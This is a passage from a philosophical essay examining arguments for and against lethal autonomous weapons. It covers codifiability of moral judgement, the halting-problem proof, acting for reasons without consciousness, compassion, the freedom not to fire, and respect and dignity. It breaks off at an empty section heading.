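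The same difficulty arises earlier, in judging whether an attack is lawful. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), writing from the US Military Academy, contrasts legal rules with computer commands. A command states an exact condition and an exact action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right". Even so, an operating system can take around 100 million lines of commands. A rule against excessive civilian harm doesn't list what counts as excessive. Soldiers who break the law of war nearly always understand what it requires, and Schieman counts this understanding as an achievement that machines have generally not matched. But he considers the problem one of engineering and leaves open whether someone will solve it.

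Purves and colleagues' claim that machines depend on a code relies on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades. Dreyfus attacked the assumption that a computer could reproduce any skilled human behaviour by following formal rules. He argued that much of what a skilled person knows is tacit and that no list of instructions would capture it.

### Systems that learn from examples

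Dreyfus formed that view when programmers still wrote most of the rules by hand. Most current AI systems instead learn from examples. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until the network's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down a principle, and often nobody can find one in the numbers afterwards. Danaher raised this objection in Philosophical Disquisitions, where he also suggested that a machine might one day copy a human brain and so need no stated principles. Language models have since strengthened the objection because they use words like "cruel" and "excuse" in situations that no programmer listed, though experiments are needed to find out how well they judge.

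A defender can reply that a trained network is still a code, because once training ends it is a fixed set of numbers and arithmetic steps that someone could in principle print out. This is true, but it changes the meaning of "codifiable". McDowell argued against rules that a thoughtful person could state and that someone with no moral sense could then apply. He gave no argument against a billion numbers that nobody could have stated. In his narrow sense of "codifiable", learning systems are a counterexample to the first premise. If the word instead covers anything that a physical process following fixed laws could reproduce, the second premise implies that good human judgement is not such a process, and nothing in Aristotle or McDowell supports that.

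Machines that learn from examples can also fail on unusual cases. In the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and a human sense of what matters. He retold a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs with tanks hidden among trees. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographers had taken all the tank pictures in the same weather. A weapon could be trained on thousands of images of scouts and none of a five-year-old girl with goats. Whether it fired at her would depend on which features it had learned from those images, and its makers might not know what those features were.

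That is a good reason to distrust such a weapon, but more examples and better testing could reduce the risk. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would hold however much the technology improved. They concede that their premises may be false, but say that if they are true, they are true of every future machine. Yet a note in their paper says they have in mind narrow systems that cannot play chess or hold a conversation. The limits of such systems are not enough to support a conclusion about all possible machines.

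### Confined weapons and inconsistent humans

In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018), the philosopher Susanne Burri examines four arguments that a targeting decision is always morally flawed if a machine makes it, and finds none of them convincing. She accepts for the sake of argument that machines cannot judge as people do. Her reply to the objection that moral judgement cannot be codified appears in a passage quoted by Arandjelović in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*. She argues that a conscientious commander need only deploy the weapons where they can recognise conditions sufficient for a permissible killing, so the weapons do not have to replace soldiers everywhere.

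Suppose a weapon attacks only one type of tank, only while it is moving, and only in a strip of desert that civilians have left. The weapon needs very little judgement because the commander who chose the strip has supplied most of it, and would leave the weapon switched off on an Afghan mountainside. But these conditions can stop being enough to justify an attack after the weapon has set off, for example if a tank crew is driving towards the enemy to surrender. Commanders already run that risk when they order an air strike, and Purves and colleagues acknowledge that bombing often gives its targets no chance to surrender. Burri's answer therefore works for some uses even if both premises about codifiability are true, but it does not help with weapons that have to operate among civilians, where much of the fighting now takes place.

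Arandjelović, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, thinks this reply doesn't go far enough. He thinks moral judgement resists codification because people are inconsistent. One person judges similar cases differently on different occasions, and different people disagree, so nobody can find a set of rules that matches all their judgements. In his view, the fault lies with the people judging, and critics who hold the mismatch against machines are asking more of machines than of people. He also objects that Burri simply assumes that interpreting a principle cannot be mechanical, even though the brain obeys the laws of physics like everything else.

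The point about physics is fair, but inconsistency, Arandjelović's diagnosis, can't be the whole explanation, because rules can be hard to write even where people agree. People agree almost perfectly about which photographs show cats, yet programmers who tried to write rules for recognising cats failed. Networks then learned to do it from examples, so failure to write down the rules for a task is poor evidence that a machine cannot do it.

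### A proof from the halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, try to establish a limit mathematically. They begin with the trolley problem, in which someone can switch a runaway trolley between two tracks with people on both. They then change the story so that one choice is clearly better but hard to recognise. You see a villain about to send the trolley towards some workmen and can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is about to change her mind, or the switch has rusted and will not move. A human and a robot would be equally unable to tell that shooting her is unnecessary.

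Their final version is meant to defeat only computers. The villain, apparently reformed, has written the software for an automatic switch and hands over the source code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The robot has all the information, and exactly one choice is right.

The proof uses a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program H could always determine this correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D receives its own code, it therefore stops only if H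 has output no, and runs for ever only if H has output yes. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any program P and any input, a programmer could write switch software that first runs P on that input and then, only if P stops, directs a train at the workmen. This software is dangerous exactly when P stops, so a robot that judged it correctly would also determine whether P stops.

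Englert and colleagues show that the task remains impossible even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. She could write the software to run P for only as many steps as the input is long, and to misdirect the train if P stops within that many steps. Every run would then finish in the promised time, but some input would cause an accident if and only if P eventually stops.

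The result is sound, but it only rules out a robot that is right about every possible program. A robot could still prove many programs safe and refuse software written in a form it cannot check. Its unavoidable failures need not be dangerous either. If the software is malicious, a robot that keeps trying inputs will eventually find the fatal one. A robot that releases the engineer only after proving the software safe will never free a guilty engineer, though it may hold an innocent one for ever.

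Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. If a computer could in principle simulate the guard's reasoning, the proof applies to the guard too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians are not subject to such limits, but few logicians have accepted their arguments. In any case, a guard checking a long program by hand would probably miss more than the robot.

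A decision to kill rarely depends on everything that someone else's program might ever do. A weapon has limited time and finite sensor data, and it must either fire or hold fire. If there is a best choice for each possible set of readings, then a correct procedure exists mathematically, even if only as an immense table that lists the best choice for each set. Nobody could fill in the table, partly because nobody knows all the right answers, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the proof.

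The proof matters more to the people who approve weapons. Englert and colleagues think their result supports the suspicion that an autonomous weapon's moral behaviour will be hard to predict or verify, because the weapon also runs a program. No general method can determine, for every possible weapon program, whether it would ever carry out a forbidden instruction. Testers therefore have to rely on samples of a weapon's behaviour or insist on a design simple enough to check.

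### Killing for no reason

Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, for instance by taking a goatherd for a scout. A practical mistake is carrying out a good decision badly, perhaps by firing too late. A moral mistake is knowing the facts but drawing the wrong conclusion about what to do. They accept that machines may come to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions uses invented figures to illustrate the problem this creates for them. If a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misreads the scene, and so selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time, it is hard to insist on using the soldier.

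Their other argument is meant to hold even against a machine that makes no mistakes at all.

1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have an attitude such as a belief or desire, or take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine that runs on algorithms has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, or for any reason.
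5. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

The third line departs from Sparrow, whose imagined aircraft had reasons for bombing the surrendering soldiers. The last line assumes that a machine can at least decide, which Heller (2023) denies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

Purves and colleagues support the first line of argument with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who longs to kill members of a particular ethnic group. When a country where that group is the majority invades his own, he enlists and kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, but always within the rules of distinction and proportionality. The other is a sociopath who enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't treat harm to others as a reason against an act. He also obeys the rules, and he is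 effective because the harm doesn't trouble him.

If a decent soldier could do the job equally well, most people would rather send him than either of these men. Purves and colleagues think this is because the reasons for a killing matter even when the killing itself is lawful. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, so anyone uneasy about sending him should also be uneasy about using the weapon. Armies recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but deploying large numbers of them as policy would be much worse.

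The requirement of right reasons comes from just war theory, under which those who go to war must have a right intention as well as a just cause. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that this applies to the leaders who start a war, and that it is plausibly enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. But Purves and colleagues argue that we care about a police officer's motives even when she is carrying out official duties. They also cite a letter in which Augustine urged Boniface to fight only for the sake of peace. Boniface was a Roman general, however, so the letter fits Dombrovszki's view equally well.

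It is also unclear whether bad motives make an act wrong or only reflect badly on the person. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a target. She thought it would be absurd to answer that it depends on his intentions, rather than on facts about the target, the war and the civilians nearby. If she is right, the racist's killings may be permissible even though he is hateful. The machine's killings may be permissible too, though in that case there is no one whose motives we could condemn.

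The two soldiers probably also arouse fears that the stories rule out. We are told that the racist will never shoot a prisoner, but that is hard to believe while imagining him. According to Arandjelović, Burri rejects the comparison with the sociopath on similar grounds. The sociopath behaves well only because decent officers give him decent orders, whereas the machine in this argument is assumed to get every case right.

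MacIntosh (2017) is more favourable to the machine, arguing that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier who may be more or less obedient or morally discerning, since in both cases we delegate the task to an agent we do not directly control. The right reasons might then be the commander's. But we can still ask what sort of agent to choose, since the sociopath was also an agent to whom the task was delegated.

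Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, uses this argument in favour of autonomous weapons, because a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but might not, and Young thinks it morally better to send the weapon than to take that chance. Judged on reasons alone, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the weapon. Arandjelović doubts that real soldiers are even likely to act for the right reasons, because they have surrendered the choice of whether to fight to institutions with a poor moral record.

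Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill from hatred compared with killing for no reason, and on how often soldiers do each. If one soldier in a thousand were like the racist and the rest acted well, many people would still choose the soldiers over the machine. But an army has to compare the machine with the soldiers it has, rather than with the good soldier Purves and colleagues use in their comparison.

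Their objection, like Vallor's, is pro tanto, and they accept that it could be outweighed if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. One of their examples is a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Such a mine would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, so it faces an objection that an ordinary mine, which makes no choice, does not. It would still be an improvement in one important respect, because ordinary mines kill civilians indiscriminately.

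The authors give no method for weighing the objection. In Danaher's invented example, choosing the soldier over the machine would mean fifteen more wrong targets in every hundred. If acting for the right reasons does not justify that many deaths, the argument supports using the machine with regret rather than a general rule that no one may delegate the decision to kill.

The objection may also apply to driverless cars, which may have to "choose" whom to hit. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and would rarely face such choices. If this distinction fails, they are content to demand a high standard of any machine that makes life-and-death decisions. Dombrovszki objects that combatants are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the accidental deaths of civilians. But the requirement of right reasons also applies to killing combatants, so this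 count would leave out most of the deaths in dispute.

### Whether acting for a reason requires experience

The argument still needs its third premise, that machines have no beliefs or desires and do not treat anything as a reason. Arandjelović quickly dismisses this premise, arguing that a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether it consists of connections between neurons or numbers in a network. This definition is too broad, since it would give a thermostat a reason to turn on the heating.

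Some philosophers think machines cannot make moral judgements or act for the right reasons because they lack phenomenal consciousness, that is, they have no experiences. In 2015 Purves and colleagues mentioned phenomenal consciousness as one possible requirement for moral judgement, alongside practical wisdom and the ability to bring one's principles and intuitions into balance. In 2017 two of them, writing with Brian Talbot, argued that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

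Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues the other side in detail. Semler imagines philosophers and engineers building a robot that has every capacity moral agency requires but no experiences, and checks each capacity to see where the project would fail. The robot would need beliefs, but someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. It would need desires, but wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. It would also need moral concepts. The robot could not know what pain feels like, but it could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do.

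The weapon would also have to respond to moral reasons. According to Semler, this involves noticing the morally relevant facts, treating them as counting for or against an act, and deciding differently when they differ. On the mountainside, a weapon would have to recognise that the figure is a child, count the harm to her against firing, and be ready to decide otherwise if the figure were a man aiming a mortar. The height rule fails this test because it responds only to height. The test doesn't obviously require the weapon to feel anything.

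Carissa Véliz, whose 2021 work Semler answers at length, describes algorithms as moral zombies. She thinks a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, although she accepts that no one has to experience every kind of pain to understand other people's. In her view, the agent must also feel moved by reasons, not only recognise them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins similarly claim in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that a machine cannot understand the value of human life because it lacks the experience that this understanding requires.

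Semler replies that people understand many wrongs they have never experienced. A man can understand why a woman's treatment at work is unfair, and we know it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we have no idea what it feels. Semler admits that these examples are weak because everyone in them is conscious of something. They do not show that a being with no experience at all could understand a wrong, and no such being exists to test.

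The argument about belief has a similar gap. The belief that Switzerland is a country usually comes with no feeling, but the person who holds it could bring it to mind at any moment. John Searle held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, a machine that is never conscious has no beliefs, and so no reasons. This seems a stronger basis for requiring consciousness than the appeal to feelings, because it would apply even to a coldly rational agent. Semler can answer that the most popular theories define belief by what it represents or by its role in reasoning and behaviour, without reference to experience.

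Semler has the better case on the narrower question of whether a machine can act for a reason, if a machine can have beliefs at all. A driver who cannot see red but knows that the top light means stop will stop for the right reason. Similarly, a machine that knew only from others that pain is bad could hold fire because a bullet would hurt the girl, though it might understand less than her parents would about the harm it had spared her.

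### The sociopathic soldier reconsidered

The sociopath in the story seems to have two defects. He feels nothing when he harms people, and he does not count the harm as a reason against acting. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person is feeling, from affective empathy, sharing that feeling. Psychopaths tend to have cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths also have wider problems in governing their own behaviour, which could explain their failings, and that some may be moral agents who know what is wrong and do it anyway. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether psychopaths can appreciate moral reasons is disputed.

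A soldier might have only the first defect. He would feel nothing when he saw the girl, but he would hold fire because she is a child who barely understands what she is doing, and he would give that reason if asked. His comrades might find him unsettling, but the objection that the sociopath cannot act for moral reasons would not apply to him. The robot Semler describes would resemble this soldier. If such a robot is possible, the analogy with the sociopath does not cover all machines.

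It does fit simpler weapons. If engineers program a weapon to call off any strike likely to kill more than a set number of civilians, it follows the limit much as the sociopath follows his orders. Adding a language model that could explain the limit would not be enough to change this, because a fluent explanation can be false. The explanation would have to describe the considerations that actually determined whether the weapon fired.

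Purves and colleagues suggest that if a machine did become an excellent moral agent, we might be obliged to hand over all our moral decisions to it, including those unrelated to war. They find this prospect troubling. Semler, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, resists that conclusion. Even machines that acted from morality, rather than merely conforming to it, would differ from people in their moral status and in feeling nothing about what they did. Semler thinks these differences, which concern the machine's standing more than its reasons, give us grounds for reserving some decisions for humans.

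## The case from compassion, refusal and respect for the enemy

A soldier who spared a child for good reasons but felt nothing for her would meet the requirement that whoever kills must act for the right reasons. Many critics of autonomous weapons would still think he lacked something. They look for the human element in how people encounter each other in war. It may be a soldier's pity for an enemy, his freedom to let the enemy go, or his recognition that the enemy is a person too.

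### Compassion

In *AI, war and (in)humanity*, an essay on the ICRC's law blog, Wilson (2025) argues that feelings might help a soldier in two ways. Wilson thinks empathy and caution matter most where distinction and proportionality are hard to apply, because they help people notice what a rule would miss. They also restrain violence by making it hard to shoot. Wilson quotes the just war scholar Valerie Morkevicius, who believes that an awareness of life's fragility makes us take killing seriously, at least on our better days.

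Wilson admits that emotions also lead to revenge killings and calculated cruelty. She answers that AI is no more predictable than people are, because often nobody can tell why a system produced a particular output. This reply is weak. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have measured how often the drugs help and harm, and testers could measure a weapon's errors similarly. Wilson also offers no evidence that feeling prevents more killings than it causes. Her conclusion is fairly modest, though, since she would let armed forces use AI as long as it only helps people decide.

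Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, made a stronger claim about perception in a 2012 report that Heller quotes. According to the report, one way to judge people's intentions is to understand their emotional state, which only a soldier with emotions can do. A guard does need to know whether a man running towards a checkpoint is frightened or furious, but that takes only cognitive empathy, and a guard who had never been afraid could still learn the signs of fear. Heller adds that soldiers often don't need to judge intentions, because a uniform is enough to make its wearer a lawful target. Uniforms are less help in a war among civilians, where a machine that misread frightened people would kill some of them. The failure would show up in the machine's record, and better training might correct it.

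Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that robots would be free of fear and anger but would also lack compassion, which it called a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Heller gives three answers. The first is that the law of war does not require compassion, though some writers claim it does. He argues that the law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the soldier feels, and that it does not oblige a soldier to spare an enemy fighter who has not surrendered, is not a prisoner and is not too badly wounded to fight. He goes too far in saying that soldiers may use any amount of force against such a fighter, since the ICRC disputed this in its 2009 guidance. But he is right that mercy towards a lawful target is usually a moral choice, so the moral argument for compassion is still open.

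He also answers that fear and anger take more lives than compassion saves. Pity cannot prevent a mistake, and he cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. As evidence of deliberate killing, he cites a project that listed 20 places where people were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

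Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, describes how strong feelings can cause mistakes. In 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq mistook a camera for a gun and killed a group of people that included Reuters staff. Lim quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests, as one possible explanation, that under stress the brain can treat the body's alarm as evidence about the world, so that a harmless object looks threatening. Software can also mistake a camera for a gun, even though it feels no alarm.

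The figures on deliberate killing support Heller less than he supposes. Governments and armed groups order or tolerate many massacres, and a government that sends soldiers to kill villagers would be unlikely to program its weapons to spare them. The figures therefore show how often compassion fails, but not how many of the victims machines would have saved. They also leave out the people soldiers decided not to shoot, because nobody counts them.

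Heller also calls the appeal to compassion out of date, because a bombardier at 25,000 feet can't see the faces of the people below, and a drone's targets may look like smudges on a screen. This is fair about bombers, but less clearly so about drone crews, some of whom have described watching people closely for long periods and finding it a strain to kill them.

Heller's last answer is that compassion can be a mistake. He takes an example from Michael Walzer, in which British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed. They discussed shooting him but scared him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have executed prisoners or murdered Jews, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose,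 even if defending its country against aggression.

The sergeant had a good point, because the danger to his men was specific and he could see it at the time. The case shows that showing mercy to an enemy can put other soldiers at risk. Heller's speculation about later crimes is weaker. Soldiers may not kill a wounded enemy who is out of the fight, even though he might recover and do terrible things, so the law does not treat every possible future harm as a reason to kill.

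Unlike Heller, who worries about soldiers who feel too much, Renic and Schwarz worry in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) about killing done with too little feeling. They accept that enraged and frightened soldiers have always murdered innocent people. But some of the worst violence in history was cold and well organised. In the Boer War, British columns swept the country for guerrillas and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara's Pentagon judged progress by counting enemy bodies. This rewarded units for killing, and soldiers came to see almost anyone in peasant clothes as a possible enemy.

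Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. Kelman described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people feel that someone with the right to decide has already decided. Routinisation breaks the work into small technical tasks, so the people doing it have few occasions to ask what it is for. Dehumanisation strips the victims of their claim to moral concern, and can also make the perpetrators feel like parts of a machine.

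Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators tend to trust a computer they don't understand, and its output comes to seem like an order. Designers, programmers and operators each handle one piece of the task. The system treats the people on the ground as patterns in data and sorts them by the probability that they are a threat. Renic and Schwarz say explicitly that they are comparing the processes involved in autonomous weapons and genocide, not equating the two.

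The history Renic and Schwarz describe also counts against relying on humans. All their examples had people at each step, presumably capable of pity, and the system overcame it. They reply that human organisations often fall short of the standard, whereas the weapons lack the capacity to meet it. That difference matters if the capacity sometimes works. In Vietnam, a soldier told that people in black pyjamas were the enemy could still look at an old woman and see that the category was wrong. A machine trained on the same category would not make that correction unless its makers had provided for it.

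Ordinary testing could easily miss this failure. If the testers had labelled everyone in black pyjamas as an enemy, a weapon that identified all such people without error would pass. The lack of compassion would show in the weapon's conduct, but only someone who asked whether the labels were right would notice it.

The same is true of compassion more generally. If it makes soldiers better at reading people or slower to kill them, a machine without it will shoot in cases where a good soldier would not, and observers can look for those cases. Engineers could try to build in the restraint without the feeling, for instance by programming a weapon not to attack a lone soldier who poses no immediate danger. If they succeeded in every case, the argument that compassion protects people would lose its force. Someone might still think that killing without any possibility of pity is worse, even if it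 makes no difference to who dies.

### The freedom not to fire

Compassion is useful only if a soldier can act on it, and the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus stresses this ability in a 2018 article that Heller quotes. Leveringhaus says that we can oppose even a robot that complies perfectly with the law of war. In his view, the enemy is a fellow human being with one life to live, and we preserve our humanity in war by keeping a person at the point of firing who is free "not to pull the trigger". He accepts that soldiers have no duty to spare a lawful target, and that mercy may be wrong towards a militia that is about to commit a massacre.

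The freedom to refuse matters most when an order is criminal. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine without moral judgement could not resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller answers that engineers could build in the basic rules of the law of war so that no single commander could switch them off. Ronald Arkin's design would require two people's permission to change the permanent rules. Such a weapon would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whoever gave the order. Soldiers can refuse such an order, but Heller thinks they are far more likely to obey it, given how many civilians soldiers deliberately kill.

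The number of dead cannot establish that, because it leaves out the people who were spared when soldiers refused orders. Heller's safeguard also depends on the people who control it, and a government planning a massacre could remove the rule or never install it. Human soldiers can refuse, so such a government has to persuade or frighten a large number of them, and some may desert, warn the victims or talk afterwards. Machines would free it from this need for cooperation. That is a strong reason to worry about autonomous weapons in the hands of a murderous government, but a much weaker reason to think that a lawful army would kill more civilians by using them.

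Leveringhaus's own argument is mainly about lawful shots, where it is less clear what the freedom consists of. Suppose a weapon used a random number generator before each lawful attack to hold fire one time in twenty. It could always have spared its target, and nobody could have predicted when it would. Yet this would not give Leveringhaus what he wants, and the people it spared would have no reason to call it merciful. The lawyer Robin Geiss, whom Heller also quotes, suggests that the irrationality in every human decision to kill may be necessary for the decision to have any moral substance. But if irrationality only means unpredictability, the random weapon's decisions are irrational too.

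The valuable thing must instead be the ability to hold fire for a reason found in the person or the situation. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think a choice is free if it comes from the chooser's own reasons without compulsion, even if the brain follows fixed laws. On their view, a machine that could act for reasons might be as free as a soldier. Others think a soldier chooses freely only if he could have done otherwise with everything beforehand, including every thought in his head, exactly the same. Machines may well lack that ability. But nobody has shown that soldiers have it, and if no reason explains why a soldier would fire in one of two identical situations and not in the other, it is hard to see how his choice differs from chance.

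A more practical version of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of free will. A decision made at the last moment can take account of things nobody knew earlier, such as a bus turning onto the road. A gunner can't recall a shell, so in this respect a weapon that can abort its own attack is better than artillery. But if the last decision should be human, someone must be able to see what the weapon's sensors detect and have time to stop it. In this form, Leveringhaus's argument supports a human veto wherever one is feasible, and it also counts against some older weapons.

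Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, valued this freedom from the target's side. He was most offended that death by machine removes any hope of mercy. Heller answers that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers fire when they are entitled to, though this figure does not show why the others hold fire. He also quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether a terror bomber's attack is any less cruel because its commander might in principle have been merciful. People under a bomber have no real hope of mercy, but a man facing a rifleman across a street may have some, and even a small chance of being spared is worth having. Duncan MacIntosh points out, however, that this hope can make dying worse, because the victim also suffers from knowing that the killer could show pity and will not.

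Testers can check whether a machine will refuse criminal orders by giving it such orders in exercises, much as researchers already study AI models that decline instructions. The freedom to decline a lawful shot is harder to observe. If a machine holds its fire once, the reason could be mercy, a fault or luck. Only a pattern, such as sparing the man in the sun at Anzio but firing at a sniper, would show that something about the target made the difference. If a machine showed the same pattern as a merciful soldier, critics could still say that it was never free to do otherwise, but no record of its shots would count for or against that claim.

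### Deciding afresh

Heyns also raised an objection that would apply even if soldiers never spared anyone. He wrote that a machine, even one more accurate than a human, cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, and that a human should "decide afresh" each time. Letting a machine decide may mean treating a person as an object. Most critics express this idea in terms of human dignity.

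The ICRC has made a similar point about intention. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows what kind of target it will attack, but not which one, where or when, and so arguably doesn't intend the specific attack. Heller replies that this is true of much ordinary warfare. Since the 1960s, helicopters have dropped the Mark 46 torpedo, which searches for any submarine within its range. In the Cold War the American navy had a deep-water mine called CAPTOR, which listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at any that came close enough. Soldiers fire barrages into areas without aiming at anyone in particular, and the crew of a B-52 knows nothing about the individuals under its bombs.

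If Heyns required a separate decision about each person who dies, he would have to condemn all of these weapons. He could accept that, and many people are already uneasy about some of them. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, although mainly because mines go on killing civilians after a war. The weapons also differ in how much the officer using them decides. An officer who drops a torpedo near a submarine has a good idea of what it will hit in the next few minutes. An officer who releases a weapon over a province for a month has decided much less, even if both have formally chosen a class of target. Heller's examples show that no sharp line separates autonomous weapons from older ones, but some of these weapons could still be less acceptable than others.

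*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025) points out that if dignity is a worth that all human beings have unconditionally, no weapon can take it away. Critics who say that autonomous weapons violate dignity more plausibly mean that the weapons' users treat people as if they had none. They then have to explain why killing people by machine treats them this way when killing them with fire or shrapnel may not.

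Lim looks for such an explanation in the argument that killing by an autonomous weapon is wrong because it is disrespectful. To show that it is disrespectful, the argument must point to some capacity that humans have and the weapons lack. Lim considers emotion, since critics say that only a being that feels can grasp what it means to take a life, and he finds four possible replies.

One reply comes from Birnbacher, who says that the victims of a bomb don't care whether a human or a robot dropped it. Lim is not fully convinced, because people can be humiliated without noticing. In the film *The Truman Show*, the producers wrong a man who lives happily without knowing that his whole life is a television programme. The other replies are that soldiers in battle rarely have time for the required feelings, that feelings can make killing less respectful, and that machines may one day have emotions.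 Lim supports the last reply with an analogy to flight, which once seemed to require flapping wings.

The reply about soldiers in battle is less damaging than it looks. If a soldier kills without a thought for the person in front of him, Heyns can say that the soldier has failed in a duty, which still holds even if people often neglect it. The reply about future emotions is sound, but it doesn't apply to weapons without emotions. It would also revive an earlier problem of Sparrow's, since we might wrong a machine with real feelings by sending it to be destroyed.

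### Sparrow's argument and its condition

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, traces the disrespect to a broken relationship rather than a missing emotion. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be aimed at them as subjects and express an attitude to them, not merely to the situation. On this account, the rule of distinction does more than limit deaths. An attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked, and so treats them as someone who is owed reasons.

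Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires a relation between two people. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, there is a person on only one side, and in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live. On this view, the killing is disrespectful however reliably the weapon tells soldiers from civilians.

Sparrow points out that the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the relation that matters is between the officer and the dead. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, it isn't even settled who the victim will be. If those soldiers can stand in the right relation to the people they kill, so can the officer who launches a robot. Heller holds that autonomous weapons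 only carry out human decisions. If he is right, this version of Sparrow's argument fails.

If instead the robot itself is the killer, it must be some kind of agent. But a full moral agent could presumably recognise its target as a person, so the relation would no longer be missing. The argument therefore needs a machine with enough agency for the decision to be its own rather than the officer's, but too little to stand in a moral relation to anyone.

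Sparrow thinks that such machines are possible. The more their makers praise their ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to see them as merely transmitting an officer's intention. But he suspects that this depends on a richer kind of autonomy than a weapon needs to select its own targets, and he accepts that some weapons under development would probably have no agency. His strongest argument doesn't apply to those. Whether it applies to other weapons depends on how far their behaviour can depart from the officer's intention before the killing stops being the officer's act, and Sparrow does not say how far that is.

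### Respect as a convention

Sparrow's second argument applies to weapons that are only tools. Shared custom partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, for example, is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead soldier feels no pain and customs differ on what counts as mutilation. Sparrow believes most people already think that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt too. If so, the officer who sends the robot does stand in a relation to the victim, but a disrespectful one.

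Defenders of the weapons object that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a robot, a drone or a manned helicopter fires it. Sparrow replies that the officer launches the robot, not the missile, so the robot is the means of killing we should judge. He concedes that an argument from custom is weaker than many critics would like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty ban.

Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, examines the evidence for this custom. Sparrow relied mainly on a 2013 survey in which 39 per cent of respondents strongly opposed such weapons and 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. The survey did not record their reasons, and some may simply have doubted that the technology worked. In a survey for Human Rights Watch, published in 2021, about 61 per cent were opposed, and two-thirds of those said that the weapons would cross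 a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 40 per cent of all respondents, a large share but not enough to establish a settled custom.

Dean then grants the custom for the sake of argument and asks how much it would matter. He imagines an enemy who believes on religious grounds that copper contaminates the soul. If bullets without copper worked just as well, an army would have some reason to use them, even if it thought the belief a superstition. That reason would be outweighed if copper bullets could end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Dean concludes that respect for customs is usually a weak duty. It rests on a deeper respect for persons, which often gives us stronger reasons to save their lives.

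The copper example may make such customs look weaker than they are. Suppose that displaying mutilated corpses would frighten the enemy into surrendering a day early and save some lives. Many people would still refuse to do it, and would think less of an army that agreed. Evidently, some customs of respect can survive even when breaking them would save a modest number of lives. Opinion is so divided that it is hard to say whether the objection to killer robots is more like the ban on mutilation or the copper rule, and the objection could become more like either one as the weapons become familiar.

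### Respect for civilians

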